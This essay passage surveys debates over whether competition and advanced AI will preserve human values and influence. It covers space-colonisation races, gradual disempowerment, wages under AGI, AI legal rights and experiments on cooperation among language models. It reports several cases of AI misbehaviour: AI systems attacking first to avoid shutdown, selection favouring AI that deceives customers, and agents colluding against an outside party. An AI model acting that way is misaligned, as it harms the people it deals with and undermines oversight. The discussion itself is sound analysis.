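Bostrom assumes that agents with better values would be less efficient. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, argues that they could be almost as efficient in a race to colonise space. He imagines two civilisations that set out at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives, and the Locusts only want to spread as fast as they can.

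The Eudaimonians and the Locusts would both send out probes that build copies of themselves at each new star. A probe would need an enormous amount of data on navigation and engineering, and an instruction to create happy lives after the race might add only a billionth to it. The data would be a small part of the probe's mass, so Shulman guesses that the instruction might slow the Eudaimonians by a trillionth. At that rate, when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, far less than the distance between neighbouring stars.

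Even that difference would eventually matter in an endless universe, but the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has to end. Until then, the Eudaimonians could be as wasteful as the Locusts whenever waste made them faster, and they could save the last galaxies for better uses. Hanson replied in the comments that this could work, but that it "does require a lot of foresight and self-control". Another commenter pointed out that it may be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a person who has it.

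Shulman's argument is convincing for goals that an agent can postpone. It doesn't help if consciousness itself makes a worker less efficient, because a conscious worker is at a disadvantage the whole time it works. If conscious minds make just 1% fewer copies in each round, unconscious ones will outnumber them by about 23,000 to 1 after a thousand rounds. The Eudaimonians could still win by sending unconscious probes with instructions to create conscious beings later, but someone has to build such probes before the race begins.

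### Selection for patience

The AI researcher Paul Christiano is even more optimistic. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), he argues that natural selection doesn't favour selfishness among agents that can plan. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to survive and gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Evolution has worked differently up to now because animals don't plan in this way and parents can't reliably pass on their values, but machines might be able to do both.

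In that case, Christiano thinks, selection would favour patience. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes and both earn 5% a year. If one spends 4% of his wealth each year and the other spends 1%, their fortunes grow by about 1% and 4% a year. After two hundred years, the patient investor has about 350 times as much as the other. Christiano expects selfish desires to lose influence because most of them concern the near future, and he thinks that people's wishes for the distant future are mostly altruistic.

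But someone can be patient without being kind, like a dictator who wants statues of himself to stand for a million years. Christiano also admitted that he hadn't dealt with how values might change during a transition to machine intelligence. He thought people would probably handle it, but put the chance above 50% rather than at 90%. One reader objected that the first machines with stable values might be too inefficient to survive competition from other designs. This is a serious problem if copying is as fast as Bostrom expects, because the impatient could take everything long before patience becomes an advantage. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique from the Center on Long-Term Risk, adds that even if people with our values dominated the future, it isn't clear that they would make it go well.

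### Hanson's case for competition

Hanson doesn't think competition among uploads would be so bad. In *The Age of Em* (2016) he describes an economy of uploads, which he calls ems, with wages near subsistence. He points out that almost every animal, and almost every human until a few hundred years ago, lived at about that level. Poor ems would work most of the time, but they needn't suffer hunger, pain or sickness.

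The economist Bryan Caplan was not reassured. In his review for Econlib (2016), he thought middle-class parents would feel worse if they heard that their child would be as poor as almost every animal that ever lived. He also thought Hanson greatly overstated how good an em's life would be.

In *Earth: A Status Report*, Hanson argues more broadly that competition has "not remotely destroyed all value". It has shaped life for four billion years and brains for at least half a billion, and he thinks that creatures with brains have, on average, had lives worth living. He expects critics to reply that creatures kept achieving their values only because those values changed along with their surroundings, but that we want our descendants to achieve our values.

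The record is evidence against the claim that competition always destroys value. It is less useful for predicting an economy of uploads, because no animal in those half a billion years could sell its brain functions separately or make an adult copy of itself within hours. It is also far from obvious that the average animal life has been worth living, since most young fish starve or get eaten soon after they hatch.

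### Carlsmith's locusts

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (July 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the people who do the work from the values that direct it. Parents can keep their children safe by hiring a security guard, even if they aren't good at fighting themselves. Similarly, human values might still shape the future after human workers can no longer compete with machines, which he thinks will eventually happen. He asks whether good values would be at a disadvantage even when machines do the work.

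Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race that leaves both sides worse off than they could have been, so both have a reason to negotiate. He is fairly optimistic about problems like this, because better technology may help people make promises that others can trust. The second is an opponent who values the race itself, against whom negotiation doesn't help.

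An agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips needs resources for later, so a utilitarian can copy everything it does until the time comes to use them. Carlsmith calls the idea that good agents can always do this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he takes from Christiano. It may fail against "locusts", which want only to grow and consume. If burning galaxies made a probe 1% faster, locusts would burn them, while anyone who wanted to use the galaxies would hesitate. Over 10 billion light-years, a 1% difference in speed leaves the slower side 100 million light-years behind, compared with a hundredth of a light-year in Shulman's example. So a lot depends on how much speed an agent can gain by wasting resources, which is unknown.

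Good agents could have other disadvantages. They may refuse to lie or steal, they may have fragile human beings to protect, and they may stop to consider whether a plan is wrong while a less scrupulous rival goes ahead.

Carlsmith allows that a world of locusts might have some value. The locusts would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and perhaps any mind that can model itself is conscious. They might also cooperate, though he doubts they would be kind to the weak. He compares such a world to nature, which some people admire and others find appalling. He cites Teilhard de Chardin as the extreme optimist, who held that power and goodness fully coincide. Carlsmith thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be so bad that we shouldn't risk it, and that the best futures would need a good deal of control over competition.

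### Would competition recreate our values?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). Millidge points out that plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no one species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising in attacking it, which gives rarer species room to survive.

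Like Wright, he thinks competition rewards cooperation, and he traces human values to this. Friendship helps people work together, and anger makes them punish cheats. Rules such as "thou shalt not steal" save us from having to work out, every time we pass an unlocked door, whether stealing would benefit us. AI systems might develop similar values if many of them had roughly equal power, could communicate, dealt with one another repeatedly and remembered who had cheated.

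But Millidge sees several ways AI could break these conditions. A system that could calculate the exact consequences of every theft wouldn't need a rule against stealing. Systems that could read one another's code might make cheating impossible, and then they wouldn't need anger at cheats. They might even merge instead of trading. A pharaoh who sent an army abroad had to worry that his general would rebel, which limited the size of his empire. An AI could send a copy of itself, so its empire might grow far larger, and Millidge thinks the final outcome may be a singleton. He hopes its values would be a compromise, because nobody would willingly join a mind whose goals they hated.

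His examples address the fear that competition makes everything the same. Bostrom worries more about the loss of consciousness, and the Mindless Outsourcers could be highly varied and still unconscious. Millidge's compromise also protects only those who have something to contribute to the merger.

### A tyranny with no neighbours

If only a singleton can protect what we value, the solution could be as bad as the problem. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of world government, accepts that a single government would make nuclear war less likely and pandemics easier to fight. But it argues that a stable tyranny with modern surveillance would be an existential risk, one that could permanently destroy humanity's potential. Wright also worries that such a state would have no competitors. Caplan's 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, explains that competitors matter because rival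 countries can defeat a totalitarian state in war or show its people that others live better.

Bostrom accepts that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent, but he treats what to do now as a separate question. He adds that a singleton could be minimal, letting people experiment and intervening only when something becomes dangerous. But a government that has to stop a dangerous type of mind anywhere in the world must first be able to find it, so it could need to watch everyone even if it had very few laws. Carlsmith recalls the Greek god Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said that one of them would overthrow him. Even well-meaning rulers might suppress every newcomer and leave the world stagnant.

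A singleton may not be the only way to keep competition from deciding the future. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* lists strong global coordination and a defensive advantage alongside world government. If defence is much easier than attack, a country that taxes its outsourcers may grow more slowly than its neighbours and still be safe from them. Its only loss would be a smaller share of the world economy.

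One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence will have the advantage in space at about 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts alone would therefore lose only about 20% of the future's value. The reader argued that distances are enormous, so whoever reaches a star system first can fortify it easily. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about this. Another reader pointed out that a strong defence has a drawback even if it works, because nobody could invade a distant society to stop it from torturing its own members.

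## Would advanced AI still have reason to cooperate with people?

A strong defence would at best let people keep what they have. They would be much safer if AI systems benefited from cooperating with them, or simply wanted to cooperate. The futurist John Smart expects that AI systems will want to. In a 2021 essay for the website Centauri Dreams, he argued that ethics and empathy hold human civilisations together, and that both grow as networks of people and machines become more complex. He thinks machines will eventually be more ethical, empathic and self-restrained than any living thing.

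Smart compares such a network to a growing body. Embryos often fail and teenagers are hard to predict, but adults are stable and have settled habits. When a reader objected that culture shapes how adults behave, Smart replied that even old people with few social ties stick to their routines. But this supports only the claim that complex things become predictable, and a predictable system can still treat people badly. He also believes that well-built networks always progress, while individuals and groups may not. If so, a network could progress by replacing its human members. Smart admits that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs".

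The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, relied on economics instead. He argued that buyers and sellers make a deal only if both expect to gain, so markets give ambitious people a productive alternative to raising armies. He cited the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2% of the value of their inventions, which leaves 98% for everyone else. He therefore wants to speed up technology, and he expects AI to make workers more productive and so better paid. "All the machines work for us," he wrote, though he didn't promise utopia. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the essay on a podcast, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, which their firm reposted in January 2026, so they presumably still stand by it.

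The effective accelerationists, an online movement that began in 2022, also want AI to advance as fast as possible. Wright describes accelerationists as people who foresee a world where disease and poverty are disappearing. The movement's founders said they had no special loyalty to biological life. They argued from physics that life tends to evolve into forms that capture more energy, so the trend they trust could continue without humans.

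In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib make a more careful case for optimism. They compare today's pessimists with Marx, who saw low wages and concentrated wealth and predicted a crisis. But wages rose, and democratic governments taxed the rich and broke up monopolies such as Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib expect markets and democracy to cope with AI too, if people update them, perhaps radically. Marx was writing about an economy that needed workers, though, and advanced AI might change that.

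### When the state no longer needs workers

Garfinkel (2021) points out in *Is democracy a fad?* that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and that democracy became common only in the last two hundred. One theory, from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, is that industry made democracy less threatening to rulers and made refusing it more dangerous. Voters could divide up a landowner's estate, but a factory is harder to divide, and its owner benefits if taxes pay for schools. He also has more to fear from a strike, and his government may need his workers as soldiers.

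Suppose a government collects 30% of a country's $100 billion output, and giving workers the vote would cost its rulers $10 billion. A strike that stops half of production would cost them $15 billion, so they give in. If machines later do 95% of the work, even a strike by every worker would cost the rulers only $1.5 billion, less than giving workers the vote. The rulers could also use machines to put down a revolt, so they wouldn't need soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Garfinkel has little confidence in any theory of why democracy spread, but he thinks a major decline in democracy is more likely than not.

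*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to the economy and culture. People steer institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions can't function without them. About 60% of American output pays for labour, and consumers, who earn most of their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. Governments need people to pay taxes and staff the police and the courts, and any of these people can refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs enough living followers to spread it. If AI systems could spread it instead, it could survive after ruining everyone who believed it.

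All of this could happen without an AI system plotting against anyone. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human officers may fall behind its rivals. Like Bostrom's outsourcers, companies and countries that replace these people give up something valuable to avoid losing to competitors.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich but have little influence. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists are flourishing while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In the more severe outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities. Government support could prevent hunger, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

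Their main precedent is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can therefore ignore its citizens. Goldstein and Salib reply that the theory applies to states that get most of their money from abroad and need only a few citizens to collect it. If many citizens owned AI systems and paid tax on the profits, they could threaten to stop paying. If one company owned all the AI systems, voters could elect a government that taxed it heavily and shared out the money. People would then still be the economy's main customers, so companies would have to make what people wanted.

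Goldstein and Salib also draw on selectorate theory, which explains what leaders do by how many supporters they need. A dictator with $1 billion to spend can give a thousand generals $1 million each. A president with the same budget who needs ten million voters could give them only $100 each, so she does better to build a water system worth $150 to each voter. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the voters have jobs.

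It does require the president to leave office if she loses. Garfinkel worries that rulers with automated police might stop holding fair elections, and selectorate theory doesn't explain what would prevent this. Goldstein and Salib suggest that technology may also give ordinary people more powerful weapons, or that AI systems may come into conflict with rulers for their own reasons. Either might restrain a dictator, but weapons that let any small group threaten a government would also let that group threaten everyone else.

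The record of rich democracies is encouraging. *Why Democracies Survive*, in the Journal of Democracy, finds that between 1920 and 2019, democracies that weakened survived more often than they collapsed, and that economic development helped to sustain them. But all those rich countries also needed workers. *When we are no longer needed*, in Tech Policy Press, describes how owners of capital came to depend on educated labour in the late nineteenth century. Because wealth and the need for workers have always gone together, we can't tell from this record which of them protected democracy. A fully automated economy would be the first to be rich without needing workers.

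People may also resist before they lose their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios include every feedback that makes things worse but none that would slow the process. He points out that people act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. If workers expect machines to make them powerless, they may strike or vote against automation years earlier, while employers still need them. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

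This makes a quiet, gradual loss of power less likely, but the upheaval could still end badly. A government that feared strikes might automate its police sooner. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so people may be best able to resist before most of them feel any need to.

### Gains from trade and a living wage

Andreessen claims that, in a free market, comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Like Ridley's slower toolmaker, people who are worse than AI at everything could still do some work more cheaply, because an AI system's time may be worth more elsewhere. But they might not earn enough to live on.

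Suppose a translator can translate 20 pages a day, and an AI system running on one machine can translate 2,000. A day of her work frees the machine for a hundredth of a day. So an employer would pay her at most a hundredth of what the machine could earn in a day doing something else, such as designing medicines.

| | Machine's daily earnings elsewhere | Most the translator can earn per day | Her cost of living per day |
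|---|---|---|---|
| **Machines are scarce** | $10,000 | $100 | $20 |
| **Machines are plentiful** | $500 | $5 | $20 |
| **Machines are scarce and compete with her for land and power** | $10,000 | $100 | $150 |

She has a comparative advantage in translation in all three cases. In the second, an employer who pays her $4 saves $1. She is $4 better off than if she hadn't worked, but she can't live on $4. In the third, she earns twenty-five times as much and still can't afford to live, because the companies that run the machines have bid up the price of land and electricity.

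The economist Noah Smith thinks the first case is possible. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion, he observes that people have so far found new tasks faster than machines have taken over old ones. He doesn't say that well-paid jobs are certain, and he accepts that competition for energy and land could be a serious problem. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* is optimistic for a similar reason, arguing that the limits on people's time and on AI's computing power are different enough to leave work for both.

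Goldstein and Salib add that human wages would tend to rise as AI labour became more valuable, as long as people and AI didn't compete for the same scarce resources. Some customers may also pay extra for a human nurse or musician, and richer customers may pay more.

Matthew Barnett (2025) is more pessimistic in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as technology that can substitute for human workers in every kind of job. A weaver whose loom was automated could learn to drive a lorry, but a worker replaced by AGI could not escape competition from it by changing jobs.

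AGI could also increase the supply of labour much faster than the supply of land and factories. If output rises in proportion to labour to the power of 0.7 when land and factories are fixed, the wage changes in proportion to

labour^(−0.3).

A thousandfold increase in the number of workers, human and artificial, would then cut the wage to about an eighth, so someone who earned $200 a day would earn about $25. If companies also built a thousand times as many factories and found enough land for them, the wage needn't fall at all. The effect on wages therefore depends largely on whether the number of workers grows faster than the supply of factories and usable land.

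Higher pay in the early years of AI would be weak evidence that pay will stay high. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* discusses a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages can keep rising if automation is slow enough but can collapse if machines take over every task. In a version that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise at first and then collapse even before automation is complete.

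*On comparative advantage and AGI* compares workers to horses, which people still keep for pleasure but in much smaller numbers than before the car. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that people could keep an advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages. Even today, trade doesn't always provide enough to live on. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* cites figures showing that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet, although comparative advantage applies to them as much as to anyone.

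Andreessen is right that three centuries of new machinery have not made human labour worthless, but he is wrong to call high employment guaranteed. He also opposes a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals". If wages fell too low to live on, people without savings would need a payment of this kind. Goldstein and Salib expect voters to demand one, but this again assumes that governments will still listen to voters.

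### Legal rights as a reason for peace

Some AI systems may have goals of their own, and people can switch such systems off or retrain them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein argued that this could create a prisoner's dilemma. An AI system that expects people to switch it off has a reason to attack first, and people who expect an attack have a reason to switch it off sooner. A promise of peace wouldn't help if neither side trusted the other to keep it.

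One proposal is to let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who break them. People and AI systems could then gain from trade every year, and would lose those future gains if they fought. Suppose an AI system expects to earn 5 a year from trade for thirty years, or 150 in total. Attacking would give it a 50% chance of taking everything people own, worth 200, and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. The attack is worth 100 on average, so the system does better to trade. But if it can't own anything, it gains nothing from peace and does better to attack.

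The same calculation shows two ways the proposal could fail. If people have so little to sell that trade brings in only 1 a year, peace is worth 30 to the system. If the system becomes strong enough to win 95% of the time, an attack is worth 190. This is Joyce's problem of the traveller who trades with his equals and robs the weak. Rights to trade are therefore most useful while people still have valuable things to offer and can defend themselves, which is a reason to grant those rights early, if at all.

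Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain that these systems would also need legal duties, which courts and police would have to enforce. An AI system that only carries out its owner's wishes doesn't need rights of its own, because a court can punish the owner.

Goldstein and Salib are more cautious about giving AI systems votes. If every AI system could vote, someone who could afford to run ten million copies could outvote the entire Swedish electorate. They suggest excluding systems that serve a particular person, capping the share of votes that AI systems can have, or limiting how many copies anyone can make.

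Property rights could create a slower version of the same problem. AI systems that kept their earnings and invested them better than people did might eventually own nearly everything, without breaking any contracts. People might accept this to keep the peace, especially if they were growing richer. But it would still be the milder kind of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Selfish machines or tame ones?

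Andreessen thinks technology and markets make natural selection "work for us", because the best ideas win. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that selection could instead make AI systems selfish. AI systems differ, developers copy features of the successful ones, and some designs spread more than others, which is all natural selection requires. Companies and armies will prefer systems that get the best results, and a system may get better results by deceiving people or gathering power.

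Suppose two AI salesmen are equally skilled, but one misleads customers and sells 10% more. If firms copy each in proportion to its sales, copies of the dishonest one will outnumber copies of the honest one by about 11 to 1 after twenty-five rounds. This can happen even if the firms' managers dislike lying, as long as they copy whichever salesman sells more.

Hendrycks also doubted that the processes that made human beings kind to each other would make AI systems kind to us. An AI system is not related to us, so Hamilton's rule for helping relatives would give it no reason to make sacrifices for us, however much we benefited. It could still gain from cooperating if we returned its favours, but only while we had something to offer. He therefore recommended deliberately giving AI systems better motives and building institutions that reward cooperation.

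The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild. Wolves are dangerous, but people bred dogs from them by keeping the tame ones. Developers can also choose docile AI systems, even in a ruthless market, if customers want them. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

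Domestication is a better model of how companies produce AI systems now, since the systems can't spread unless people choose to build and use them. But people don't always breed animals to be gentle with everyone. The owner of a guard dog wants it to be affectionate with his children and fierce with strangers. Similarly, a company may want an AI system that is honest with its managers but misleads its customers, and an army won't want one that is kind to the enemy.

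### Experiments with AI players

In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes reported an early test of whether AI systems cooperate with one another. Twelve copies of the same language model played a donor game, each starting with 10 units. In each round, every donor chose how much to give to another player, who received twice that amount. Donors could see how that player had behaved earlier. After each generation, the six richest players survived, and six new ones wrote their own strategies after seeing the survivors' strategies.

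Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups of GPT-4o. The Claude groups did even better when players could give up some of their own resources to punish others. Results varied between runs of the same model, so small differences at the start may have mattered.

In 2025, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado compared language models that reason step by step before answering with models that don't. Each player had 100 points and could keep them or put them into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the players. With four players, someone who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so each player always does better by keeping the points. But everyone ends up with 200 if all four contribute and only 100 if none does. In one comparison, a model without step-by-step reasoning contributed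 96% of the time and a reasoning model only 20%. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, another 2025 study, found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were poor at sustaining cooperation.

This is some, though not strong, evidence against Smart's view that more intelligence brings more empathy. A player who keeps her points in a one-off game may just have worked out the rules, and the models in these experiments are now old. A reasoning model might also cooperate better than a simpler one when cheating would mean losing a valuable partner.

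In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered AI models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, varying the chance that a match would end after each round. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished cheats, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with opponents who took advantage of them. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to forgive. These differences suggest that developers' choices influence how cooperative a system is, which gives the domestication argument some support. They also suggest that trust can be dangerous, because the most trusting models did badly in a hostile tournament.

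Even if AI systems cooperated perfectly with one another, we wouldn't know how they would treat people. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had cooperated with one another the month before, against an outside party's interests. Ridley's rival AI systems might agree to leave one another alone and exploit everyone else. The same skill at keeping promises could also help them honour an agreement with people, so the most useful experiments would let AI players gain by cheating human beings.

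### Could people and AI become one organism?

Trade and law leave people and AI systems as separate parties that could come into conflict. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that the two could instead come to depend on each other so much that natural selection would act on them as a unit, as it does on a cell and its mitochondria. This would be a major evolutionary transition like those Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed. Rainey and Hochberg present it as a speculative possibility.

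Selection would favour such units only if their parts succeeded or failed together. This could happen if each family had its own AI system and passed it on to its children, and families with more helpful systems had more children. An AI system that harmed its family would then tend to disappear along with it. At present, millions of people use copies of the same model and can quickly switch to another, so which models spread depends far more on companies' decisions than on how many children their customers have. Human generations are also much too long for this kind of selection to keep up with new models.

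If AI shared people's fate, it would have a much stronger reason to keep them alive than trade provides, because it couldn't leave or replace them. But people wouldn't necessarily be free. Mitochondria, for example, have survived inside other cells for well over a billion years, but they have lost nearly all the genes their free-living ancestors had. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes, and our cells destroy mitochondria that stop working.

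## How much should past progress count in a forecast?

We know of no species that has lived alongside machines smarter than itself, so anyone forecasting how this will go has to start from the record of other things. Optimists usually start from human progress and the many failed predictions of its end.

### Failed predictions of doom

In his 2010 talk, Ridley recalled that when he was a student at Oxford in the 1970s, people said that population growth was unstoppable, famine was inevitable, chemicals would cause an epidemic of cancer, acid rain was falling on the forests and the oil was running out. He pointed out that none of these disasters happened. Pinker gives more examples in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow wrote that if the nuclear arms race continued, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years. In 1999 many people feared that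 computers worldwide would fail at midnight on New Year's Eve.

These failures are a good reason to give little credence to a new prediction of collapse that is backed only by confidence. Macaulay made the same point, with fewer examples, in his question to Southey. Simple extrapolation also has a good record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts predicted political and economic events less accurately than statistical rules that extended past patterns. Some trends have also survived severe shocks. Hughes (2010) notes in *Belief in Progress vs. Rational Uncertainty* that the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues technology kept improving exponentially through wars and depressions.

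People who compile lists of failed predictions of disaster leave out the warnings that came true, such as epidemiologists' repeated warnings of a pandemic in the years before 2020. Other predictions failed because people acted on them. Governments limited the sulphur that power stations could emit, and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing their computers before 2000. And no list could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record that it came true.

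### When a record can be extended

A record stops being a good guide when its cause disappears, as when ships no longer needed the port's coal. It is also a poor guide to dangers it doesn't cover. If a lift has carried up to eight people ten thousand times without an accident, that is excellent evidence that it will carry eight safely tomorrow. But the record doesn't help much if the owner wants to move a grand piano, because nobody has put anything so heavy in the lift.

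A forecaster can therefore safely extend a record of progress only if its causes will persist and the record could have shown the kind of failure she is worried about. Advanced AI may change the causes, since governments and employers might stop needing people. The second condition seems to fail for an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential), because a record of continued progress could not include one. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, points out that extinction would require events that have been extremely rare or have never happened, which makes any estimate very uncertain.

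Hughes quotes the French philosopher Denis Diderot, who warned in 1769 against the fallacy by which "a transitory being believes in the immortality of things".

### Which record?

Anyone who forecasts from history has to decide which past cases count as similar, which statisticians call choosing a reference class. The forecast depends a lot on that choice.

| Reference class | What the record shows | What it suggests |
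|---|---|---|
| **The world since 1800** | Longer lives, fewer child deaths, less poverty | Welfare will keep rising |
| **All societies since farming began** | Growth in size and complexity with many collapses, and no clear gain in welfare for most of the time | Organisation will grow, but people may not benefit |
| **All species** | About 99% are extinct | Humanity will die out eventually |
| **Changes in the pace of economic growth** | Two changes, each to much faster growth | Another change could come, with unknown effects on welfare |

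The record of species is quite reassuring about the near future, although it sounds the gloomiest. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of roughly one in 10,000 per century. A forecaster who used only this figure would worry less about the next century than most people who study nuclear war do.

The last row comes from Hanson's 2000 paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He divided economic history into hunting, farming and industry. The world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. A forecaster in 1700 who extrapolated from thousands of years of farming would have expected output to double by about 2700, but it grew about fivefold by 1900. Hanson concluded that another change might come within a century and make the economy double in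 days, though he said the evidence was weak.

The argument from past progress is weak because it rests on only two changes, farming and industry. They also give us no reason to be confident that a third would be good, since farming didn't bring the gains in health that industry eventually did.

There is no formula for choosing the right reference class, but we can ask which cases share the causes that matter. The period since 1800 is clearly the best guide to child deaths over the next ten years, because vaccines and sewers will still work. Hanson's changes are a closer match for a world in which machines do most of the work, but they provide hardly any data.

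### A small yearly danger

Suppose an existential catastrophe has a 0.2% chance of happening each year. The chance of at least one in a century is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

If there is a 0.2% chance of disaster each year, about 82% of centuries will pass without a disaster, and income and life expectancy can rise throughout. Living through such a century therefore favours the hypothesis of no risk over that of a 0.2% annual risk by only 1 to 0.82, or about 1.2 to 1.

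A longer record would be much better evidence if the danger were old. At a risk of 0.2% a year, the chance of surviving the ten thousand years since farming began would be about one in 500 million, so we can be fairly sure that people haven't faced that much danger all along. But if the danger began with nuclear weapons in 1945, only the years since then are evidence about it, and the chance of surviving from then until 2026 at the same yearly risk is about 85%.

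The same risk can seem very different when stated per year and when stated over a long period. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that confusing the two has led people to overestimate how much good they can do by reducing such risks. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.2% a year, humanity would last only about 500 more years on average. But if people halved that yearly risk every century, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 67%. A forecast for the distant future therefore depends heavily on whether the yearly risk will fall, which we can't determine from two centuries of rising incomes.

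### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for cases like this, in which something could have happened many times but hasn't. After *n* quiet years, the chance of at least one event in the next *m* years is

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

After 81 years without an attack, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/83, or about 1.2%, that one will happen in the next year, and 100/182, or about 55%, that one will happen in the next century. A constant 1.2% chance each year would give 70% over a century. Laplace's figure is lower because each further year without an attack would be evidence that the danger is small.

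The rule assumes that before we saw any evidence, every yearly chance of an attack from 0 to 100% was equally likely. This starting assumption, called a prior, implies a 50% chance of an attack in the first year. Few people would have a good reason to believe that, and other priors give different answers.

| Starting point | Next year | Next century |
|---|---|---|
| **Every yearly danger equally likely** | 1.2% | 55% |
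| **Danger probably around 1%, as if from 98 earlier quiet years** | 0.6% | 36% |
| **Every yearly danger equally likely, and 1945 counts as a year with an attack** | 2.4% | 80% |

With ten thousand years of data, these starting points would hardly matter. With 81 years, they matter a great deal.

The rule also uses only the count, so it ignores the Cuban missile crisis and the fall in the number of warheads since the Cold War. An attack would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, since a war could stop after one bomb. For the first year of a new technology, when *n* is zero, the rule gives a 50% chance of disaster, which comes entirely from the prior.

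### The anthropic shadow

A record of survival may be misleading because only survivors can read it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this makes people underestimate dangers that could have wiped them out. Suppose a planet has a 50% chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption in a given million years, and its people have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 200 inhabited planets, 100 have an eruption, and people survive on 10 of those and on all 100 of the others. So only 10 of the 110 planets that still have people, or about 9%, have had an eruption, even though the true chance was 50%.

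The error grows as the event becomes deadlier. If nobody could survive such an event, every observer would find none in their past, and Ćirković and colleagues say that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on that past. They apply this to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Evidence that doesn't depend on our survival can help, such as telescope searches for asteroids instead of counts of old craters on Earth.

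Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence that the danger is low, and that this cancels the bias. He compares two studies of people who eat a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians learns nothing from the fact that none died of a heart attack at fifty. But if the researcher picks ten young people at random and they all live to 100, that is good evidence that the diet is healthy.

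We can see how the two effects cancel by imagining two kinds of planet. Dangerous planets have a 1/2 chance of an eruption in each period, and quiet planets have a 1/11 chance. On both kinds, people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After eleven periods, the inhabitants of one planet find traces of exactly one eruption.

| | Dangerous planets | Quiet planets |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
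| **Still inhabited after eleven periods** | about 1,400 | about 391,000 |
| **Still inhabited, with exactly one eruption** | about 540 | about 38,600 |

One eruption in eleven periods is a more typical record for survivors on dangerous planets (39% have it) than for survivors on quiet ones (10%), which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But so few people survive on dangerous planets that anyone with this record is about 72 times as likely to live on a quiet planet as on a dangerous one. The observed frequency of one in eleven is therefore a good estimate.

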